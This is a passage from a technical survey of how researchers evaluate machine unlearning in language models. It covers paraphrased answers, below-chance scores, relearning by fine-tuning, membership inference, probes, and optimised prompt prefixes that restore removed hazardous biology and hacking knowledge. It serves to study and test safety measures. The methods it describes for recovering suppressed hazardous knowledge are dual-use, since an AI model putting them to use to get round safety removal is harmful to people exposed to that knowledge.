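where h_θ and h₀ are the layer's activations in the new and the original model, x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts, u is a fixed random direction, c is a scale, and the two α's are weights. Forget texts therefore produce something close to noise at that layer. The layers after it may still hold the knowledge, but they no longer receive the input that would normally bring it out.

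### Gibberish and paraphrase

Li and colleagues show what the first two methods can do to a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about invented authors through fine-tuning and then has to unlearn some of them, in this case a tenth.

After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the jobs of an author's parents by repeating the word "always" over and over. This counted as perfect forgetting because all three of the benchmark's forget measures were 0.00, including the probability of the right answer and the word overlap with it.

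When asked after NPO which language another author writes in, the model replied "She mainly writes in English", the same answer as before in different words. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, so by these measures the unlearning had largely worked.

"English" is an easy guess that a model might make even if it had never read about this author. A comparison with a model retrained without the forget set gives better evidence. A judge model rated how close each model's answers were in meaning to the original answers, and the answers after NPO were considerably closer than the retrained model's.

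Li and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever probability the original answer loses goes to other answers. Suppose the original wording has a probability of 90%, a paraphrase 8%, and everything else 2%. If unlearning removes the original wording and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 80%. In the experiment, both methods at first raised the probability of the model's most likely alternative answers. Gradient ascent later made these answers very unlikely too, while under NPO their probability stayed high.

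Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss broken output. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally got 73.2% on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on hazardous biology. The GradDiff version got 26.4%, but it also got 24.9% on the general benchmark MMLU, so it was near chance on both. The damage to the NPO version is harder to detect. It got about 27% on WMDP-Bio and 54.6% on MMLU, well above chance, yet it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The benchmarks missed this because they only compare the probabilities of the four options.

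Scoring what the model writes can instead overstate forgetting, because refusals and gibberish count as wrong answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) attributes some low scores to this. It doesn't explain every low score, since models unlearned with a method called ELM gave 90% of their answers in the right format and still got only about 30% right.

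### Why chance is the target

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual assumption that successful unlearning brings accuracy on four-option questions close to 25%. If a model has no information about which option is right, and the right option is equally likely to be in any position, its accuracy will average 25% regardless of how it tends to pick answers.

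A score below chance isn't better evidence of forgetting than a score at chance. If a model chooses the right option on only 10% of four-option questions, someone who rules out its choice and guesses among the other three will be right (1 − 0.10)/3 = 30% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. If the model always ranks the right option last, picking its last choice gives 100%. To avoid the right answer reliably, a model needs information about which answer is right. Gradient ascent can easily produce this avoidance because it lowers the right answer's probability regardless of how probable the wrong answers are.

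Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, call this "reversible anti-knowledge" and test for it. Their method trains a model both to suppress facts about invented people and to say that it doesn't know them. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the forget set from 61.67% to 5%. But the model had learned to refuse, which it can do without knowing the right answer. When they disallowed refusals, accuracy was 15.83%.

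This score is still below chance. The percentages fit a set of 120 questions, on which guessing would score this low only about 1% of the time, so the model probably still avoids the right answer a little. But this tendency is hard to exploit. Ruling out the model's first choice and guessing among the rest gave 28.07% accuracy, and the model ranked the right answer last 24.17% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

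A rival method that steers the model towards refusing did well on surface measures, but when the same test prevented the model from refusing, it chose the right answer 45.83% of the time. Chen, Wen and colleagues also ran their own method without its training on retained data. The forget score improved to 3.33%, but the model refused every retained question.

Accuracy on a four-option forced-choice test can also fall below 25% for more ordinary reasons. An unlearned model may favour the letter A on a test where A is seldom right. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) checks for this by asking ten questions with the options in all 24 orders. Accuracy still fell from 94.6% to 47.5% after unlearning, so a preference for one position can't be the main cause of the drop, although ten questions is a small sample. A question may also contain a tempting wrong answer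 that misleads anyone who doesn't know the fact being tested. Chance is used as an estimate of how a model that never saw the forget set would score, but that model's actual score can differ from chance.

### Changing the question slightly

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained material separately. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented something about the forgotten author and named the retained one correctly.

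Unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One that had learned to prefer refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help, although it usually answered the retained question when that was asked alone. The embedding-corruption method uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then scrambles the input. It classified the example prompt as a retained question, so the model named both authors. Gradient ascent was much more stable, but its answers to retained questions were worse to begin with.

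They then took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning with RMU. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points, to near chance. The same edit generally raised the original model's accuracy, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out. This comparison controls for the edit and shows that unlearning made the model fragile. If one virus name can make the model miss a question it otherwise gets right, a low score on hazardous biology questions, which are full of such terms, is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

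A more robust version of RMU scored below chance (25%) in every category of these edited questions. If the model tended to choose "SARS-CoV-2", which is always wrong here, it could score below chance without any information about which option was right, so the low scores don't necessarily mean it was avoiding the right answers.

Thaker and colleagues also got almost perfect TOFU scores without unlearning anything. Their filter returned a refusal whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or the answer. It missed one question, which gave only the author's last name. In an early version of the embedding-corruption method, the classifier for WMDP relied on a similar shortcut. The test software introduced each question with its topic, and the word "college" appeared only in topics to be retained. Without that introduction, the classifier was right 37% of the time.

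### Side behaviours

The direction used in RMU affects more than the forgotten topic, although a random direction seems neutral. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random direction with directions tied to concepts such as truthfulness or sentiment, and added them to the activations of forget texts. The table shows the results for the model Zephyr-7B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and the last column is the share of negative film reviews that the model labelled positive.

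| Direction added | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Negative reviews labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Random | 25.4–25.6% | 55.8–55.9% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| Truthfulness | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% | – |
| Negative to positive sentiment | 26.5% | 54.8% | – | 44.9% |

The forget and retain scores are similar for all three directions, so they don't show that one of the models had started to misclassify film reviews. The retain term was supposed to protect material like these reviews, which have nothing to do with biology or hacking. The random direction moved the sentiment result by only 3.5 points, so general disruption explains little of the change. Dang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the effect deliberately, but that it is also a hidden risk.

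### Comparison with a retrained model

Retraining a large language model without the forget set usually takes too much compute, so the clearest comparisons come from small image classifiers. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced a framework called RULI and applied it to CIFAR-10. They focused especially on "vulnerable" images, which a network has memorised so strongly that its outputs reveal they were in the training data.

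They tested four methods. ℓ1-sparse prunes the smallest weights and then fine-tunes on the retained images. Scrub trains the network away from its own earlier predictions on the forget set. GA+ applies gradient ascent and then fine-tunes, while NegGrad+ does both at once. The table shows each network's accuracy.

| Method | Forget set | All retained images | Vulnerable retained images | New test images |
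|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 57.5% | 94.84% | 45.10% | 88.36% |
| Scrub | 65.0% | 97.58% | 70.10% | 89.63% |
| GA+ | 66.6% | 94.42% | 62.50% | 84.24% |
| NegGrad+ | 81.0% | 96.93% | 80.96% | 85.74% |
| Retraining | 59.5% | 99.79% | 96.19% | 90.71% |

On vulnerable retained images, the unlearned networks averaged 64.67% accuracy, compared with 96.19% for the retrained one. The networks had probably memorised these images individually instead of learning them through general patterns, so a method that weakens memorisation of the forget set can easily weaken memorisation of these images too. Such a loss barely changes the overall score. If 100 of 25,000 retained images lost 31 points of accuracy, the average would fall by only about 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100 the gap was smaller, at 80.3% against 99%, and GA+ showed no loss.

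The forget column also shows why chance isn't always the right target. The network retrained without the forgotten images still classified 59.5% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. An unlearned network that scored 10%, which is chance with ten categories, would have lost much of the ability it could have gained from those similar images alone.

### Mistaking a dataset for a memory

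When retraining takes too much compute, researchers often use membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. *DUSK* (2025), for instance, scores how differently a model treats the forget set and text it wasn't trained on. The ideal score is near zero. A negative score means the model still treats the forget set too much like training data, and a positive one means unlearning suppressed it too much.

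This only works if the unseen texts are otherwise like the forgotten ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published datasets for testing membership inference and found that none met this condition. In one of them, WikiMIA, the training examples are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the unseen examples cover events from 2023 on. The best published method identified 43.2% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. A simple classifier that used only the words on the page, without querying a model, identified 94.7%.

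Even a one-month gap left differences, with research papers from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase tied to a conference deadline. In an unlearning test, a forget set that is older than the comparison texts could make a model seem to remember what it has lost. If the comparison texts are easier to predict, they can hide what the model still remembers. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate any such method without unseen examples from the same distribution.

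*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing models instead of texts. For a single example, it compares models that learned and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it, so both groups are tested on the same example.

Naderloui and colleagues separate two comparisons. The first tests whether unlearned images can be told apart from images that were never in the training data, when both are shown to a network that has been through unlearning. The images that were never in the data serve as a sham control, because the network went through every step except learning and removing them. The second tests whether the outputs of an unlearned network can be told apart from those of a retrained one. For random images from one class, accuracy on the sham comparison was 51.7% with ℓ1-sparse and 53.3% with Scrub, where guessing gives 50%, while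 accuracy on the comparison with retraining was 65.6% and 65.1%. Most of the detectable difference from a retrained network therefore came from the procedure, not from a remaining memory of the images. For vulnerable images, however, accuracy on the sham comparison rose to 65.5% with Scrub, so the network still responded to them differently from images it had never seen.

### What a trace proves

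Unlearned language models are also easy to recognise. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, even with prompts unrelated to the forgotten topic, and larger models were easier to detect. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy.

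Such a trace proves that the model differs from one retrained without the data, so the unlearning falls short of the strict definition. It can also compromise privacy, because if a model breaks down only when asked about a particular person, an outsider can infer that the developer tried to remove information about that person. But the trace doesn't prove that the model still has the information. Deepak and colleagues point out that an outsider may be able to identify what a model unlearned even when nobody can retrieve the knowledge. For example, the model that repeated "always" revealed that its developers had targeted the author, but not what his parents did for a living.

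Evidence that a model has retained knowledge has to depend on the content of that knowledge. For example, the model might paraphrase a fact it couldn't have guessed, or avoid the right option more consistently than chance would explain. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues look for such evidence in the model's weights. They translate parts of the weights into the words those parts promote, then check whether the words still describe the unlearned concept.

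Leaked content doesn't always come from the unlearned model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data after exact retraining, when outsiders have access to the model from both before and after. The retrained model wasn't trained on the removed data, so the information must come from the older model, and comparing the two only helps the attacker locate it.

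## Does fine-tuning an unlearned model uncover old knowledge or teach it anew?

Researchers usually look for retained knowledge with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model a little and check which answers come back. A 2024 result by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues recount, did much to make these tests persuasive. RMU had cut Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set, which should contain nothing hazardous, raised the score to 62.4%.

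One explanation is that the model still had the knowledge, and a few training steps undid RMU's disruption of the activations. The other is that the fine-tuning taught the model something that raised its score.

The model got about 410 more of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions right, and the five samples, which were about other subjects, can't have contained those answers. But fine-tuning can raise a multiple-choice score without teaching any facts. It can make a model better at answering with a letter, or teach it patterns in how people write such questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge would seem to recover much of it by learning this one rule. That score is well below the 62.4% seen here, so hidden knowledge is the likelier explanation, but a smaller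 recovery would be ambiguous.

### Facts that can't teach each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the fine-tuning data shouldn't be able to supply the answers. They start from a strict definition. Unlearning removes the answer to a question from the weights if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, Y the right answer, and I the mutual information between them. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 and the training data had reflected this. Full removal means that the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers only questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, since a model that has forgotten the date can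 still tell that the organization isn't a million years old.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy:

1. They collect facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. They unlearn both sets.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. They test it on V.

If the unlearning only stopped the model from giving answers of this kind, training on T should also restore its answers to V. Since T contains no information about V, the right answers must come from the weights. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers and the model answers 90% of V correctly after training on T. That accuracy leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the weights must have held at least 0.53 bits per answer on average. At 50% accuracy this minimum is zero, which is consistent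 with removal but doesn't prove it, because a different kind of fine-tuning might have recovered more.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried GradDiff, RMU, and a method that trains the model on sentences stating the wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%. Their score is

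$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU | General questions, with unrelated subjects in T and V | Pretraining | At least 88% |
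| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and hacking, without closely related questions | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, training on T restored high accuracy on Years.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Training on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. Deeb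 and Roger acknowledge that the test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### How solid is the 88%?

The design works only if training on T doesn't improve accuracy on V in a model that never learned either set. Deeb and Roger checked this for the invented birthdays, which can't have been in Llama 3's pretraining data. When they trained the untouched model on T, its best score on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

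The excess probably comes from picking the best result. In the main experiments, the reported score is the highest of 36, from six learning rates with accuracy on V measured after each of six passes through T. The best of 36 independent sets of guesses on 157 questions would average about 32%. Scores from the same training run aren't independent, so the real figure is somewhat lower. Still, if the control went through the same search, 31.2% isn't evidence that T teaches anything about V. The search also inflates the recovered scores, but only by a few points at most, and it inflates the original model's score too, so it can't explain a return to nearly the original level.

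A bigger problem is that guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scores 60%, a model that guesses and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A rate of 88% then means a score of 53%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original. The problem is more serious for the birthdays. If the original model scored 98% on them, the untouched model's 31.2% would itself be a recovery rate of 32%, so "under 35%" could mean that almost no knowledge came back, though it sounds as if up to a third did. GradDiff and the wrong-answer method may therefore have removed the birthdays almost completely, or at least hidden them from this test.

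The other three datasets have no such control, because Llama 3 learned those facts in pretraining. This matters little for Years, since knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model date the accession of a Spanish king. It matters more for WMDP-Deduped, because removing related questions doesn't remove their writers' habits, such as making the right answer the longest, and 628 examples might be enough for a model to learn those habits. The original model would also learn them from T, which would push the recovery rate towards 100% whatever the unlearning did.

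Small flaws in a dataset can also change the result. In an earlier version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and training on T did recover the unlearned information. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, training no longer recovered most of the information unlearned with GradDiff or the wrong-answer method. The duplicates gave conflicting dates, so they can't simply have supplied the right answers, and it isn't clear why they mattered so much.

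### A gain with nothing to recover

Feng and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the never-trained control on TOFU, a more widely used benchmark about invented authors. The small model Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it can't have known anything about those authors. The team turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its 200 authors. When they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. In a relearning test, the same gain would have looked like a failure to unlearn.

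Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains "spurious correlations" and that fine-tuning on retained data may introduce knowledge about the forget set. But the gain could have several sources, and only some of them involve knowledge about the authors. The team treats each question as being about a different person, but there are ten questions about each author. Unless the split kept all ten together, a training question that mentions an author's birthplace could help with a test question about the same author's language. Phi-1.5 may also just have become better at answering with a letter, which requires no new knowledge about any author. Or the right options may differ from the wrong ones in length or detail, and a model can learn that difference without reading the question.

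Further controls could tell these explanations apart. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on questions in the same format about an unrelated subject would show how much of the gain comes from the format. Giving the trained model the options without the question would expose any cues in the options, and splitting the questions by author would stop facts from carrying over from the training questions to the test questions.

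The source of the gain hardly matters for deciding whether unlearning failed. Phi-1.5 had no memory of the authors, so none of its gain is recovered memory, and a fair test would subtract all of it. The source does matter when applying the figure to another model. Llama 3 already handles multiple-choice questions well and may gain little from practice, while a model whose question-answering broke during unlearning may gain a lot.

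In a second experiment, the team took one model that NPO had unlearned with multiple-choice questions and another that RMU had unlearned with running text. They fine-tuned each on retained biology material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when its format matched that of the unlearning. Feng and colleagues take this as a warning that the outcome depends on how much the tester knows about the unlearning. It is also modest evidence for hidden knowledge. If relearning worked mainly by teaching the format of a multiple-choice test, multiple-choice data should have worked best for both models. (Prompts can inject information too, and a score also depends on how the test reads off the model's answer.)

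### Topic or wording?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that relearning depends less on how close the fine-tuning data are to the forgotten topic than BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, had suggested. In BLUR, relearning seemed to work better with closer data. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the closest set described the character, a middle set was about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant was "Lorem ipsum" filler text. But the sets differed in size, and BLUR trained for one pass through each, so larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the other two sets.

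Filler text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, but a higher score after training on it isn't clear evidence of hidden knowledge. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the original model's answer. If unlearning had left the model writing broken sentences, any training that made it write normally again would raise the score, even if the facts in its answers were wrong.

Their experiment with TOFU is more convincing, because it requires an exact name. A version of Llama 2 had learned about all 200 authors. Yoon and colleagues unlearned ten of them, then asked for an author's full name, given details such as the date and place of birth. They compared two sets of relearning data:

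- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born;
- requests for the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the test.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, even with many relearning steps. Fine-tuning on the name questions about other authors recovered names after only a few steps. It also recovered more names than the same-author questions did when the model had been unlearned with NPO or Scrub.

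The name questions can't have taught the model the missing names, because the questions don't contain them. A model also couldn't plausibly guess the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthday and a city. A control model that had never seen the authors is valuable in most relearning tests, but here it could hardly score above zero. Training on data that did contain the name, next to the right birthplace, failed to bring it back, so in this case restoring the form of the question did more than supplying the information.

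The team's explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrases. They split each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is") and its keyword (the name), and compared the average loss on the two:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A higher loss means the model gives the words a lower probability. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the template faster than the name. Practice on similar questions then restores the template, and the model produces the name again.

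Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to syntax, but what they measure is cruder. The similarity of two texts s₁ and s₂ is

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, and |s| is the length in characters. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23. However, the two sets also differ in what they ask for. One practises going from a birthplace to a name, and the other gives the name and often asks for something else. The type of task could matter as much as the sentence structure.

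The similarity measure does little to explain the Harry Potter result. The three sets used there scored between 0.177 and 0.189, and the Latin filler was slightly more similar to the test than the text about wizards was.

They then paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. After 50 steps of unlearning, relearning recovered no names. The names may really have been gone, but the paraphrasing had also cut the similarity between the relearning data and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22, which by the team's own account weakened the test. Relearning with equally varied name questions would be fairer.

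Varied wording may also partly explain why the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment did not come back, since they unlearned each fact in several phrasings. It can't be the whole explanation, because they did the same with facts from pretraining, and those came back. They suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is more superficial than what it learns in pretraining, and easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model new facts for it to unlearn, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

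### Models that never learned it

Researchers can test more directly what fine-tuning teaches by using a model known to lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all their data and others on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. They also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on forget texts and tries to preserve them on other texts.

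Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking and brought back the hazardous knowledge, but it didn't improve the filtered models. Both kinds of model had the same architecture and the same fine-tuning, so the articles can't have taught the answers, and the circuit-broken model must have kept them.

Fine-tuning on the hazardous biology documents themselves can teach a model the material, but it was slow here. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. If learning the material from scratch takes that long, a nearly complete recovery from five samples is hard to explain as learning.

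A rising score still doesn't prove that a model has learned facts. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents to make them wrong. Training on these should have taught the filtered models nothing true, yet it often raised their scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to exploit cues in the questions.

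WMDP-Bio has many such cues. The team gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table shows how the team's own models did on these guessable questions and on the rest.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
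| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The filtered models scored about 40% overall, not 25%. If someone used unlearning to remove hazardous biology from the unfiltered model, and fine-tuning then raised its score from 25% to 40%, the fine-tuning might have recovered only knowledge that a filtered model also has.

Filtering could also lower a score by removing examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training part of MMLU, after removing any that contained terms on their list. On the less guessable questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weakly filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't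 explain the gap of nearly ten points between them.

Practice mattered little here, probably because the models had already seen millions of documents with questions and instructions. The two points are therefore a fair estimate of the gain for an undamaged model with similar experience. They don't show how much Phi-1.5 gained from the format, or how much a model damaged by unlearning would gain.

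### Why a filtered model is an imperfect reference

The ideal reference model lacks only the forget set. The strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from its list. These made up more than 8% of the pretraining documents and must have included harmless biology. If the reference model has lost ordinary biology, an unlearned model that kept only that can outscore it and seem to have kept hazardous knowledge. Hazardous documents that the filter misses can raise the reference model's score and hide knowledge that the unlearned model kept. The filtered models' 34–35% on the less guessable questions could come from missed documents, general biology or remaining cues, and the score alone doesn't show which.

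A filtered model has also never been through unlearning, so it has none of the damage unlearning causes. If an unlearned model gains ten points because fine-tuning repairs its ability to answer questions, the filtered model won't show a matching gain. Applying the same unlearning method to the filtered model first would make it a proper sham control. O'Brien's models are also weaker than others of their size, so their scores can't be used as estimates of how a Zephyr or Llama model would score if it had never learned the material.

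With small image generators, researchers can train an exact reference. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, unlearned the digit 1 from a model that draws handwritten digits and male faces from one that draws portraits. They fine-tuned each unlearned model, and a reference trained only on the retained images, on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps. They then compared how much the share of forgotten images in the output had changed:

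$$\Delta = \frac{|p_{50} - p_0|}{|r_{50} - r_0|}$$

Here p is the share for the unlearned model, r is the share for the reference, and the subscripts count relearning steps. A value of 1 means both changed equally. The unlearned portrait model relearned faster than its reference, which suggests that it still encoded male faces. The digit model relearned more slowly than its reference, and Mandal and Gottwald take this to mean the knowledge was gone. But a model that only lacked the knowledge should relearn as fast as the reference. A slower one must differ from the reference in some other way, and whatever slows it down could also be hiding knowledge it still has.

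Another way to avoid teaching the model is to read its activations without training it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) do this with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell memorised text from similar text the model hasn't memorised, and test the probe on passages it wasn't fitted to. In one experiment, they taught a tiny transformer nine secrets, then trained it to imitate a model that had never learned them. The chance that it would complete a secret fell to 0.0026%, but the probe still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the model that had never learned the secrets.

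A probe also needs a never-trained control, because a classifier can find patterns that have nothing to do with memory. Rupa and Andy take the probe's accuracy at recognising memorised text and subtract its accuracy at telling two unmemorised texts apart. They call the difference the memorisation gap. It averaged 0.323 across the layers of the language model Pythia-70M, and 0.188 in an untrained copy with random weights. Almost three fifths of the average gap therefore needed no training, although in the later layers the gap was large only in the trained model. A probe that recognises a memorised passage also shows only that the model treats the passage differently, not that anyone could recover it.

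### When little comes back

Developers now design unlearning methods to withstand relearning tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6% on questions about hacking. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and training on T raised it to 54.6%. With the best new combination of methods, the score was 25.9% after unlearning and only 31.6% after training on T, while MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original model's.

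Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by where unlearning changes the activations. Most methods mainly change the few directions along which activations vary most, and relearning reverses these changes first. Theirs leaves these directions out of the unlearning objective, so that it works on the many directions with little variation. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that relearning undoes is about

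$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T_r is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose relearning has undone 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone only about 2%, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90%.

By this formula, the change is slow to reverse but not permanent. Xiao and colleagues add that the training signals along the minor directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited relearning might not restore them. Their account is about how hard it is to undo the unlearning. A method could make that very hard and still fail Deeb and Roger's definition, which depends on whether the weights still hold the answer.

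The 31.6% could be close to what a model without the knowledge would score, since O'Brien's filtered models score at least that high on hazardous biology. But those models were filtered for biology, not hacking, and results from a different model on different questions can't establish the right baseline for Llama-3.1-8B.

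## Can prompts and answer formats supply the knowledge they seem to find?

A prompt can also give a model knowledge that it lacks, most obviously by containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on the questions with and without the abstracts. Even models trained without documents on hazardous biology did well when the prompt included the abstract. Scores obtained this way measure how well a model reads the abstract rather than what it remembers from training.

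Filtered models also trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. If a model can't use an answer in its prompt, its failure to answer from memory is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### What a prefix can hold

An optimised prefix is a string of text, often meaningless to a reader, found by a computer search for text that makes a model more likely to give the wanted answer when placed before a question. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier result in which a 100-token prefix, fitted to fewer than ten questions, brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55% after unlearning. They ask whether the prefix uncovered knowledge the model still had or supplied the answers itself.

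Their argument counts bits. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so encoding 55% of the answers to about 1,300 questions takes

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

Each token in the prefix is one of about 32,000, so the whole prefix can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The first figure is too high, because guessing already earns 25%. For four equally likely options, the least information that can raise accuracy to p is

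$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3 \text{ bits per question}$$

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right. At 55% this comes to 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for the whole test. The prefix therefore has nearly four times the room it needs, which makes the argument stronger than Feng and colleagues' own numbers suggest.

But capacity is only an upper bound on what the prefix holds, and the answers would still have to get into it. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The search also used the original model, which still knew the material, but only its activations on those few questions. It's hard to see how those activations could have supplied hundreds of other answers.

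A prefix could encode a general habit much more easily. "Choose the longest option" takes about five tokens, or 75 bits by the same count, and following this rule scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A search using a handful of questions might well find a prefix with a similar effect, though the rule alone wouldn't reach 55%.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this copy. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge about the forget set.

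In this experiment, however, the search used a model that had seen every answer, whereas the unlearning test had no such source of answers. The higher score also doesn't prove that the prefix carried answers. The prefix may have given the model a habit, or helped it express biology knowledge it already had, since this model had never been through unlearning. Training the copy on wrong answers would help to distinguish these explanations, because a prefix that carries specific answers should then lower the original model's score. The experiment does show that a prefix can add 14 points when there is no unlearned knowledge to recover.

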